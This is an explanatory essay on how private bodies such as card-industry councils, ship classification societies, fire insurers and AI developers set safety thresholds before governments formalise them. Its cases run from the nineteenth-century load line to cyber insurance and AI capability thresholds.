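# Private bodies as interim setters of safety thresholds before governments formalise them

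## What a safety threshold is, and who sets one before the law does

From 30 June 2007, a merchant that took payment cards generally failed its security scan if any scanned system had a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher on a severity scale from 0 to 10. The card industry set this threshold in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Technical and Operational Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors (ASVs)* (2006). In 2009, Nevada required merchants to comply with the industry's full security standard, apparently becoming the first American state to do so.

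A safety threshold is a stated value of some measure at which a consequence follows. Governments set many thresholds, such as speed limits and radiation dose limits. But insurers, auditors, certifiers and industry groups often settle on a number years before a government does, and people may find that number as hard to ignore as a law. An interim threshold is one that a private body applies while no public authority has set one for the same risk. In artificial intelligence (AI), these private bodies include developers, who publish the levels of capability at which they will add safeguards to a model or hold it back.

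Every threshold has a measure, a cut-off value and a consequence. In the card rule, the measure is the base score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an open framework that rates a software flaw by its complexity and its impact. The cut-off is 4.0, and the consequence is a failed scan, after which the merchant has to fix the flaw and arrange another scan. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010), the scores come where possible from a database that a US government institute maintains, the Council sets the cut-off, and the card networks (American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa) decide the deadlines and fines. A private body can therefore base a threshold on a public measure and leave the penalties to others.

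The Council also wrote exceptions that apply whatever a flaw's score. A flaw that only lets an attacker knock a website offline never causes a failed scan, while one that lets an attacker inject commands into the site's database always does. This is probably because card networks lose more money when thieves copy card numbers than when a shop's website goes down.

Before 2009 the 4.0 cut-off was a de facto threshold, meaning one that people must meet in practice although no law requires it. Nevada then formalised it, which means giving a threshold legal force through a statute, a regulation or an official standard. One section of the Nevada Legislature's *Security and Privacy of Personal Information*, the chapter of state law on data security, requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the "current version" of the industry's standard. The section doesn't mention 4.0, but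 the standard requires quarterly scans, and the number appears in the Council's guide for the firms that carry them out. InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009) identified only one earlier state, Minnesota, which had adopted a single subsection. In most of the country, merchants still had to meet the same threshold without any law requiring it.

### Compute, capability and risk

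*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between compute, capability and risk thresholds for the most capable general-purpose models. It sorts thresholds by what each one measures and what it can be used for.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model becomes subject to certain rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A US executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 and required developers to notify the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to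 Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can forecast it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But it is only an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to bring more capability, which can bring more risk, but both links are loose. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look and some early precautions, not to decide whether a developer may release one.

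A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as giving instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. The cut-off is often a description in words, and testers judge whether a model meets it by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Regulators had yet to use capability thresholds in 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had them, each in a safety framework, a published policy that states the developer's thresholds and what it will do on reaching them. (OpenAI called its own "risk thresholds", although it defined them by capability.)

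Koessler and colleagues consider capability thresholds the best available trigger for extra safeguards, because capability is more closely linked to harm than compute is, and testers can evaluate it more reliably than anyone can estimate risk. Capability is still a proxy, since the harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well the rest of society has prepared. Developers in 2024 seemed mostly to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and to leave out how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

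A risk threshold is defined directly by the likelihood and severity of harm. For AI, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. AI companies did not appear to have clear risk thresholds in 2024, so the paper takes its examples from older industries.

In US aviation, each failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so dividing the target equally among them gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. If the assumed number were 1,000, the limit for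 each condition would have to be ten times stricter to achieve the same overall safety.

Rocket launch rules also show that a safety threshold means little unless the reader knows which risks it covers. US regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers, explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The stated limit more than tripled, but the total permitted risk hardly changed, because the three old limits added up to 90 in a million, or roughly 1 in 10,000.

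The UK nuclear industry uses two cut-offs. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which typically means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Both figures remain in the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors. Under the draft, an operator that exceeds the upper cut-off can expect heavy regulatory attention and possibly a shutdown. Inspectors should stop seeking improvements once the risk is below the lower cut-off, provided that the estimate is credible.

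Risk thresholds express the risks of a cyberattack and a biological attack in the same unit, so a company can allocate its safety effort consistently. They also set the acceptable level of risk before anyone has a finished model to defend. But the risk is hard to estimate because AI has a short record of incidents, and a company that wants to go ahead can bias an uncertain estimate downwards. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to work out which capabilities would push risk past the limit, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions.

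Mature industries have not agreed on the right level either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. Engineering alone cannot explain gaps that wide, which also involve judgements about what a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty. The paper treats regulators as the most legitimate people to make those judgements.

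Regulators can set thresholds without making them law, as the aviation and nuclear figures show. US regulations require a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", but the one-in-a-billion figure comes from guidance, currently *System Design and Analysis* (2024) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In it, the FAA disclaims "the force and effect of law" and lets manufacturers show compliance in other ways. Meeting the number may not be enough, because no single failure is allowed to lead to a catastrophe. ONR likewise gives its risk framework "no legal status". Who set a threshold is therefore a separate question from whether it has legal force. The EU's compute threshold was set publicly and is law. The card industry's 4.0 threshold was set privately and applied de facto, but it now has legal force in Nevada. An interim ends once a public authority sets a threshold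 for the same risk, even if only in guidance.

### What gives a private body its hold

A private body cannot prosecute anyone, so it needs some other hold on the people who are to meet its threshold.

Insurers have a reason to set safety thresholds because they bear losses. They can refuse cover, charge more for it or attach conditions. CSIS argues that building owners in the United States follow fire codes mainly because they could not otherwise get fire insurance. Private bodies draft those codes. Fire insurance underwriters founded the best known of these bodies, the National Fire Protection Association, in 1896. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them.

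Auditors and certifiers sell assurance, and their influence depends on someone else wanting to see the certificate. Lloyd's Register, which classifies ships, used this influence in 1874 when it made a painted load line a condition of classification for certain new steamers, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation. Industry groups can exclude firms, so a firm that needs membership, or access to a network the members run, has to accept the group's terms. AI developers have the most direct control, because nobody outside the company can use a model that its developer doesn't release.

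These holds often work together. In the card scheme, the Council sets the number, a Council-approved scanning firm chosen by the merchant decides whether the merchant passes, and the card networks impose the penalties. A merchant who wants to dispute the number would have trouble finding one organisation responsible for setting, applying and enforcing it.

Interim private thresholds resemble self-regulation, among other arrangements. In self-regulation, people set the rules that bind them. Some interim thresholds fit that description, but the card networks backed a scan requirement that applied to merchants. Self-regulation also need not be interim, since it can run for decades alongside a public regulator that has set its own threshold for the same risk.

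When a government commissions a standard, it has already decided that there should be a threshold, and it asks private engineers or a standards body to write one to its brief. A private body that sets an interim threshold acts before the government has made that decision. It has no brief, so it picks the measure and the cut-off for its own purposes, as the card industry did.

Delegation differs in that the power comes from the government. The FAA, for instance, has designees who act on its Administrator's behalf in certifying aircraft, and a designee who rejects a design is using the agency's authority. CSIS wants governments to do something comparable for AI by licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess AI systems against auditable standards. An insurer could set the same test without anyone's permission, because its position would come from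 the money it stood to lose rather than from a licence.

### Three hard cases

The definition has to cover a developer that sets a threshold for its own models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. It paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026) and released the model with stronger protections.

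This example has all the parts of a threshold. The measure is skill at finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. The cut-off is doing so across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The consequence is a set of safeguards, which partly affected outsiders because OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers before anyone else. OpenAI had already used the same framework in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also lists evaluations for both High and Critical levels.

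The Critical level is a capability threshold and a form of self-regulation. It is interim for as long as no public authority has set a threshold for the same risk. Its de facto force is more doubtful, because OpenAI wrote the threshold and can rewrite it, whereas no merchant could change the 4.0.

A blanket AI exclusion, a clause that removes every loss connected with AI from an insurance policy, is not a safety threshold because it does not specify how safe a system must be. It has a consequence but no measure of safety and no cut-off. Use of AI could be called the measure, and any use at all the cut-off, but then a hospital that spends a year testing its system is treated the same as one that tests nothing. Neither is covered for AI losses, and neither can get cover by being more careful. CSIS describes insurers who exclude AI as regulating "by withdrawal", and the effect on a business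 may be severe.

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, which publishes exposure limits for chemicals in workplaces, is harder to classify as public or private because hygienists employed by government founded it. Its limits are private because its members do not set them on a government's behalf. The society is not an agency, and an employer who exceeds one of its limits breaks no law unless a government has adopted that limit. However, an official who has helped to write a limit in a society committee is well placed to use it at work, so such a limit has a more direct route into official practice than one that an insurer devised.

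## How a private threshold comes to bind without a law

A private threshold usually comes to bind people in five steps:

1. Losses, or the fear of them, create demand for a number. The people who pay for accidents want a quick way to tell a good risk from a bad one.
2. A body that already has data or inspectors writes one.
3. A gatekeeper, meaning anyone whose approval or service people need, attaches a consequence to the number, such as refusing to insure whoever misses it.
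4. Other gatekeepers copy the number, because it is the only one available and working out another would be slow.
5. Ignoring the number becomes costly, even for people who think it is wrong.

A number can stall at any of these steps. The load line, a mark on a ship's side showing how deep the ship may sit in the water, took about 50 years to get through them. Parliament argued over it for much of the second half of that period, so the official record shows who followed it, who ignored it and why.

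### The three-inch rule

The more hull a ship has above the water, the better it copes with heavy seas. Sailors and insurers measured this by freeboard, the height of the deck above the waterline. According to Bosun's *Safety at Sea*, a newspaper history from 1932, the usual guide by 1834 was two to three inches of freeboard for each foot of depth in the hold. Both Bosun and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Plimsoll line* report that three inches became a fixed rule around 1835. *The Plimsoll line* attributes the rule to Lloyd's Register, the society that inspected ships and graded them for insurers, while Bosun attributes it to London's underwriters.

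Applying the rule took one measurement and one multiplication. It required 3 inches of freeboard per foot of depth of hold, so a ship with a hold 16 feet deep needed 4 feet of freeboard. Underwriters in Liverpool preferred a sliding scale, from under 3 inches per foot for shallow holds to as much as 4 inches for the deepest, with allowances for the ship's age and shape and for the season.

The three-inch rule was voluntary, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation accepts that many owners ignored it. Lloyd's Register doesn't seem to have policed it. A Royal Commission investigated unseaworthy ships in 1873, and Lifeboat Magazine's *The Unseaworthy Ships' Commission* reprints a summary of its first report. The commissioners found that the Register dealt only with a ship's construction and equipment. The salvage associations of London and Liverpool, which looked after wrecks for insurers and had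 agents in ports around the world, were the ones who monitored how deeply owners loaded their ships. The London association backed the rule and warned owners who broke it, and in cases of dangerous overloading a warning usually worked.

Owners did not have to put a ship on the Register, but they had reason to heed it because a ship with a good grade got better terms for insurance and freight. Some insurers went further than a warning. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the MP William Forsyth told the House of Commons in 1874 that a company in South Shields refused any ship with less than 3¼ inches per foot. The government also copied the number. According to Bosun, it required three inches per foot on ships it chartered, and more on those carrying troops.

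Forsyth, an MP who wanted tighter rules, even believed that the insurers' three-inch rule of thumb was already law under an Act of 1873. It apparently wasn't, because the Royal Commission declined that September to recommend any such law. His apparent mistake suggests how official the number had come to look.

Many ships still sailed with far less freeboard. Forsyth cited a government return that listed 55 overloaded ships in 20 days of March 1874, most with between 2 and 3 inches per foot. Samuel Plimsoll, the MP who led the campaign for a load line, said that since the middle of 1873 he had reported hundreds with less than 1 inch per foot.

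The Commission's evidence shows how owners avoided the consequences. Several societies kept registers, and an owner could apply to whichever offered the most favourable grade. Witnesses also described hundreds of old wooden ships that had left Lloyd's Register because their owners wouldn't repair them. Insurers competed for business as well, and a fully insured owner lost little if the ship sank and so had less reason to take care, a problem known as moral hazard.

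The crew were the people most at risk and least able to refuse to sail. Forsyth said that magistrates had imprisoned 420 sailors in 1872 for refusing to go to sea. Passengers had more protection. According to Hansard, the responsible minister told the Commons in 1875 that government officers fixed the freeboard of each emigrant ship. The commissioners asked why nobody could do for sailors what private associations did so usefully for underwriters. The likely answer is that marine insurers had to pay for ships and cargo but paid nothing when a sailor drowned.

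### One ship under the rule

In early 1875 the *Marquis of Lorne* left Glasgow to cross the Bay of Biscay. Its hold was 17.2 feet deep, so the three-inch rule required:

17.2 × 3 = 51.6 inches, or about 4 feet 3½ inches of freeboard.

The ship had 2 feet 2½ inches of freeboard, about 1.5 inches per foot and roughly half of what the rule required. Plimsoll asked in the Commons whether anyone had tried to stop it. According to Hansard, Sir Charles Adderley, President of the Board of Trade, the department in charge of merchant shipping, accepted the measurement. But he said the raised structures at the bow and stern added so much buoyancy that his officials had thought it wrong to stop the ship. He called depth in the water, taken alone, "a very imperfect and misleading test".

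Another ship from Glasgow, the *Arthur*, had a hold of almost the same depth and an average freeboard of 2 feet 3½ inches, an inch more than the *Marquis of Lorne*. The Board stopped it and had 130 tons of cargo taken off. Both decisions may have been right, because hulls of the same depth can differ greatly in shape and strength, but an owner could hardly have predicted them. An owner could have predicted the result under the three-inch rule, which both ships would have failed because their freeboard was about two feet too low.

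The rule was also becoming outdated. Bosun explains that it suited sailing ships, which had fairly uniform proportions, but that steamers came in too many shapes for it. In 1867 the Institution of Naval Architects proposed a formula based on a ship's breadth and length. The minimum freeboard was one-eighth of the breadth for a ship up to five times as long as it was broad, plus one thirty-second of the breadth for each further breadth of length. A ship 32 feet broad and 256 feet long, or eight breadths, would have needed 4 + 3 = 7 feet. This formula took more account of a ship's shape, but a better threshold replaces a worse one only when a gatekeeper adopts it, and the London Salvage Association was still using three inches per foot in 1873.

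### Plimsoll and the owner's line

Plimsoll was a coal merchant who entered Parliament in 1868 and took up the cause two years later, after hearing the Newcastle merchant James Hall speak against overloading. His book *Our Seamen* caused a public outcry in January 1873, and the government appointed the Royal Commission that March. Glover (2020), in *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation*, argues that Plimsoll was careless with facts and that other people solved the problem. Glover has a family connection to the dispute, since his great-grandfather's brother wrote a rebuttal of *Our Seamen* and later chaired Lloyd's Register. But the commissioners also found an error in Plimsoll's evidence. He told them there had been three official inquiries into shipwrecks in 1869, when the records showed 37. They still credited him with drawing attention to avoidable deaths.

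Most of the Commission's witnesses opposed a fixed load line. A cargo that was safe in summer could be dangerous in winter. Some warned that British owners would move their ships to foreign flags, and owners of small coastal vessels said that a load-line law would send them to the workhouse. The commissioners were also reluctant to make the government responsible for how merchants ran their ships. They declined to recommend a legal line based on the depth of the hold.

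Plimsoll's own bill failed by three votes in June 1874. When the government dropped a weaker one in July 1875, he shook his fist at Prime Minister Benjamin Disraeli, and the public took his side. Within weeks Parliament passed a temporary Act, which it made permanent in 1876.

The 1876 Act required a disc twelve inches across on each side of the ship, with a horizontal line through the middle, but left the height of the disc to the owner. The disc showed the depth to which "the owner intends to load the ship", in the wording reproduced alongside the later law in The Hongkong Government Gazette's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1890*. Glover records that critics called this arrangement a farce and a delusion, and the senior official at the Board of Trade said he had never liked it.

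The Board's one real power, which it had held since 1873, was to detain ships it believed unfit for sea. By May 1874 it had detained 264 ships and decided 247 of the cases, finding only 13 of the ships fit to sail. Plimsoll credited this power with a fall in the number of ships that vanished, from 109 in the first five months of 1873 to 47 in the same months of 1874. His figures need some caution, and the weather may have been better in one year than in the other.

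The Board had the power to detain ships, but no numerical limit on loading came with it. The Board could still stop a ship loaded only to the disc, because it didn't have to accept the owner's choice of where to put the disc. The commissioners had anticipated this problem in 1873, when they wrote that some rule on loading would be better than an official's arbitrary opinion. By the 1880s shipowners had their own reason to want a threshold.

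### Lloyd's Register writes a better number

Lloyd's Register was well placed to supply one. Its chief surveyor, Benjamin Martell, had drawn up freeboard tables in 1873. He based them on reserve buoyancy, the watertight volume of a ship above the waterline, which keeps it afloat when it takes on water. In 1874, as described earlier, the Register made a load line compulsory for one new type of steamer. Martell then had the Register's surveyors report how deep ships sat in various ports. By January 1882 he had tables for every type of vessel.

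The Board of Trade appointed a committee of experts in late 1883 under Sir Edward Reed, a former chief constructor of the navy. The committee included shipowners and people connected with insurance, and in August 1885 it agreed unanimously on a set of tables. Marine Review (1921), an American trade journal, describes these as the Register's 1882 tables with changes the Board wanted, such as different freeboards for different seasons. This supports the Register's own claim that Martell did most of the work.

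The new tables required a higher percentage of reserve buoyancy for large ships than for small ones. A steamer 120 feet long needed 22 per cent, and one 408 feet long needed 35 per cent. *Instructions to surveyors*, in the New Zealand digital library NZETC, lists the committee's separate tables for three types of cargo vessel and for sailing ships. Within each table, the freeboard also depended on the shape of the hull. *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, also in NZETC, gives figures for an iron ship 280 feet long and 28 feet deep. The ship needed 6 feet 4 inches of freeboard if its hull filled about 64 per cent of a box of the same dimensions, and 6 feet 9 inches if it filled 76 per cent. The three-inch rule would have given both hulls the same freeboard, somewhere under 7 feet.

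The tables still weren't law, but the Board of Trade's *Instructions to Surveyors* made them hard to refuse. The Board told its officers not to detain a cargo ship for overloading if it carried a line that matched the tables and stayed within it. A certificate from Lloyd's Register was enough to prove the match. Ships with no assigned freeboard would receive "particular notice". If a ship sank and turned out to have carried more than the tables allowed, the Board would bring the owner before the court of inquiry and ask for its opinion of the owner's conduct.

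An owner could reject the tables without breaking any law, but the ship would attract inspectors in port, and a delay before sailing was expensive. The tables had become a de facto threshold, though no longer an interim one, because the Board had adopted them.

Parliament formalised the 1885 tables in June 1890. The new Act replaced the words about the owner's intention, so that the disc now marked the deepest line to which it was "lawful to load the ship", and it fixed the disc's position by those tables. (Some histories, including Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety*, give the date as 1894, but the text of the 1890 Act contains the change.) According to Hansard, Lord Herschell, who presented the bill in the House of Lords, said that most shipowners had accepted it. Lloyd's Register had already assigned lines under the tables to many British ships, and their owners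 had little to lose from a law that made competitors follow the same tables.

Foreign owners copied the number as well. Marine Review reports that many German ships carried lines from British societies before Germany had any rules of its own. When the Germans wrote their own tables in 1903, they started from the British ones and updated them for newer types of ship.

### Fire and electrical codes

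American fire insurers went through the same steps faster. Electric wiring was a new cause of fires in the 1880s and 1890s, and insurers had no common way to judge it. William Merrill, an electrical inspector who had worked at the 1893 Chicago world's fair, opened a testing laboratory in 1894 with money from insurance underwriters. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products and lists those that pass. An inspector or shopkeeper could then look for a label instead of testing a lamp or switch.

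The underwriters' National Fire Protection Association began in 1896 by standardising automatic sprinklers. Installers around Boston faced nine standards for pipe sizes and sprinkler spacing, so a single standard saved everyone trouble, whether or not it was the best of the nine. A national electrical code followed in 1897. Cities and states adopted these codes over the following decades, as a later section describes.

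Fire insurers had a reason to care about buildings they didn't insure, because a fire in an uninsured warehouse could burn down the insured shop next door. It therefore made sense for them to put pressure on whole towns as well as on their own customers. Insurers still do this in the United States, where the Insurance Services Office, which supplies them with data, grades communities from 1 to 10 on how well they enforce their building codes. Insurers can charge less in communities with good grades, which gives residents a reason to want a competent building department even if they have never read the code.

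### What happens when a condition is missing

Insurers could count shipwrecks and fires, inspectors could check hulls and wiring, and most owners could not easily do without insurance. The threshold was weak wherever one of these conditions was poorly met.

Everyone knew how many ships sank, but the commissioners in 1873 found that witnesses disagreed about how many had been overloaded. Many ships sank after collisions or while carrying no cargo, and when a ship vanished with its whole crew, nobody was left to describe how it was loaded. Better evidence came only with a later Royal Commission, which attributed 30 of 65 missing ships to overloading. Herschell used that figure in 1890 to suggest that overloading had killed about 434 of the 944 people lost in missing ships over eight years, though he admitted that the estimate was rough. Without such a count, an industry can still settle on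 a number by custom, but it has little evidence to offer anyone who disputes the level. Cyber insurers have a similar problem, because methods of attack can change before insurers have enough claims to learn from.

Anyone on the quay could see a ship's freeboard, but the strength of its hull was harder to inspect, so owners could meet the threshold while making the ship more dangerous. At a given depth in the water, a ship and its cargo together weigh a fixed amount. If the builder takes 100 tons of iron out of the hull, the owner can load 100 more tons of cargo without submerging the load line. Lord Eslington, one of the commissioners, made this objection in the 1874 debate. Plimsoll conceded the point but answered that this danger lay in the future, whereas overloaded ships were already sinking, and that surveys could deal with flimsy hulls later.

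The 1885 tables addressed this objection by applying in full only to ships of the highest class. Their standard of strength was the Register's own construction rules, and a weaker ship had to carry less. A threshold on a visible feature may need a second threshold for features that inspectors can't see. Crash-test ratings ran into a similar problem when some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the test struck.

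The Earl of Ravensworth also worried in 1890 that owners would stop using their own judgement and load every ship down to the legal line. Lord Balfour of Burleigh replied for the government that a line did not guarantee safety, but that an obviously overloaded ship was dangerous and officials should stop it. Both were probably right. A minimum standard helps most with owners who would otherwise have fallen below it, and it may make some careful owners less careful.

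Whether a private rule was binding in practice depended mostly on the strength of its gatekeeper. Since 1860, underwriters in New York had refused to insure a grain cargo unless the shipper followed their rules for stowing it, which were meant to keep it from shifting and capsizing the ship. London's salvage association wrote letters about overloading, but an owner who disliked them could find another insurer. Rules like New York's can spread widely without a law. In 1880, a parliamentary committee that examined grain cargoes recommended making compulsory what most shipowners already did voluntarily.

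A private threshold tends to stop binding the owners who most need it. The ships that had left Lloyd's Register, for example, were the ones that most needed inspecting. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA face the same difficulty, because a customer they turn away can try a supplier that doesn't screen. Hansard records that in December 1890 a minister told an MP that the new load line law covered all British vessels, whether or not Lloyd's had already marked them. The law did not cover foreign ships. The Board could stop an overloaded foreign ship in a British port, but Ravensworth complained that in ports abroad British owners would have to compete for cargo with ships that had no line.

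## Insurers' conditions of cover and refusals to cover

An insurer can refuse cover, as the company in South Shields did for ships with too little freeboard. But it earns nothing from a customer it refuses, so it usually tries other ways of enforcing a threshold first.

A condition of cover makes a safeguard part of the contract. Cyber insurers, for example, may require multi-factor authentication, in which staff give a second proof of identity as well as a password. Insurers can also lower the premium, the price of the policy, when a customer reaches some level of safety. Customers can see from a condition what they have to do, but often can't from a premium, because they aren't shown how the insurer calculated it.

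Insurers use audits to check whether customers meet the threshold. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and uses the inspection scores to adjust each premium. An insurer that doesn't inspect can still investigate after a loss and refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms. By then the harm has happened, so the refusal mostly serves as a warning to other customers.

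An exclusion usually applies no matter how careful the customer is, but it can still prompt customers to act. In the late 1990s insurers excluded losses from the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000, and pressed customers to fix their systems. This probably worked because the fault had a known fix and a fixed deadline.

### When a discount makes a safeguard worth buying

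Suppose a company buys $10 million of cyber cover for $50,000 a year. That is 0.5% of the limit, at the upper end of the usual range that Trout reports. Each year the company has a 2% chance of a breach that costs $1.5 million. It pays the first $250,000, and the insurer pays the other $1.25 million. A new safeguard costs $8,000 a year and would cut the chance of a breach to 1%.

Without insurance, the safeguard would save the company an average of 1% × $1.5 million = $15,000 a year, so it would be worth buying. With insurance and a fixed premium, it would save the company only 1% × $250,000 = $2,500 a year, so the company does not buy it. The other $12,500 of benefit would go to the insurer. This is moral hazard, and it can arise without carelessness or bad faith by the company.

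A discount can solve the problem. The company needs at least $5,500 ($8,000 − $2,500) off its $50,000 premium, or 11%. The insurer can afford to take off up to $12,500, or 25%. Any discount between those amounts leaves both the company and the insurer better off.

But the insurer has to know that the safeguard is in place. If an inspection costs $10,000, only $2,500 remains for a discount, and the company won't buy the safeguard. A questionnaire costs almost nothing, but the company can say it has the safeguard when it doesn't. Inspections make more sense for large policies, where the possible savings are much bigger. Insurers told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of their attention.

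The insurer could instead make the safeguard a condition of cover and offer no discount. The company will then buy the safeguard if the cover is worth the extra $8,000 and no other insurer sells the same cover without the condition.

### Two views of insurers as regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers do much of the work of a regulator by estimating how much harm an activity causes, deciding which safety measures are worth having and monitoring the people they cover.

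Trout summarises several reasons Ben-Shahar and Logue give why insurers would want less danger. Once an insurer has fixed a premium, any fall in losses is profit. Lower losses also allow lower prices, which attract customers. And a customer who agrees to take precautions is probably a better risk than one who refuses.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers, particularly those that specialise in one industry, sometimes reduce harm, but they doubt that this happens often. One of their objections is that if an insurer pays to make its customers safer, a rival that paid for none of that work can offer those customers a lower price.

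A liability insurer, which pays when its customer has to compensate someone else, can also cut its costs without preventing any harm. Trout cites research that found that insurers coached employers more on avoiding discrimination lawsuits than on treating staff fairly. Other research found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about breaches from coming out.

The two views are compatible because cover weakens a customer's reason to take care, while the insurer's efforts strengthen it. Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm overall only if customers were taking too little care to begin with.

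The evidence is mixed, as this account predicts. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Another study found strong evidence that motor insurance makes drivers less careful. Pollution insurance seems to do little to prevent small, frequent releases and may increase them, but it appears to reduce catastrophic ones such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

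### Crash tests

American motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959. The Institute crash-tests new cars and publishes a rating for each model. The ratings matter because buyers can compare models and carmakers don't want to come last, but a poor rating does not stop anyone from selling, buying or insuring a car.

Insurers were better placed than anyone else in the market to test and rate cars for crash safety. A few companies hold most of the insurance market, so they could agree to share the cost far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. People would have had little reason to trust a carmaker's rating of its own cars, whereas insurers gain from a safer car whoever makes it. Trout notes that insurers were testing how well cars protect people in a crash long before the federal road safety agency did, and that they later lobbied to make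 airbags compulsory.

Trout cites a study which found that the Institute's headlight ratings correlate with how often cars crash at night, which suggests that the ratings measure real differences in safety. The correlation can overstate the effect of a rating, though, because careful drivers may be more likely to choose well-rated cars.

However, carmakers can design for the test. The Institute's small-overlap test, in which the front corner of a car hits a barrier, originally covered only the driver's side. In 2016 the Institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating on that side too. Manufacturers that had strengthened only the driver's side gave drivers real protection but did much less for front-seat passengers. The Institute then began to rate the passenger side as well, which it could do quickly because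 it owned the test and didn't need permission to change it.

Trout considers this kind of cooperation between insurers an exception. Cyber insurance is a more typical case.

### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, officials and companies hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and offer discounts to firms that used them. They also hoped insurers would update their requirements at each annual policy renewal, while a government might need many years to pass one regulation.

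The market grew, and insurers asked for safeguards. Applicants had to fill in long questionnaires about whether they encrypted data, used multi-factor authentication, installed software updates regularly and had a plan for responding to an attack. Some insurers made particular measures a condition of cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff judge that insurers failed to spread effective security. Insurers' questionnaires cover whether a firm has a safeguard, but not whether it works. A firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it has forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Checking properly takes technical experts and a lot of testing, and insurers competing for new customers were reluctant to pay for that.

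Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. In the example above, this means a company gets no discount for spending money on security.

Insurers also had poor data. Victims often had no duty to report an attack, and past claims soon became a poor guide to future ones as methods of attack changed. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who raised premiums sharply. Some insurers may have avoided keeping detailed records of incidents because people suing their customers could obtain those records. In 2022, ten years after the meeting, Congress passed a law that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

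Other writers view insurers more favourably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. CSIS argues that underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and on what terms, determined what corporate security looked like in practice, but later accepts in the same paper that the market never matured as a private regulator. Both claims could be partly true, because an insurer can spread a practice widely without checking that anyone does it well.

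The evidence that insurers' requirements reduced losses is much weaker than the evidence that the requirements spread. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers paid out only about 32% of cyber premiums in claims, according to Trout. But high prices and low coverage limits can produce a figure like that even if customers are no safer. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers have had trouble identifying which safeguards matter most, so it is hard to show that any one safeguard reduced breaches.

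Trout points out that even a crude premium, based on a company's size and industry, makes risky business more expensive, so companies may do less of it. But such a premium gives them no reason to do that business more carefully.

### How insurers are withdrawing from AI

Many company insurance policies date from before generative AI and neither include nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. In 2025 brokers generally expected such policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour, as Trout explains. Insurers had therefore taken on a risk they had never charged for.

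Nobody knows exactly how much AI risk insurers carry through silent cover. A July 2026 report cited by CSIS, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits if businesses worry about silent cover. But Lockton Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, also found in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks.

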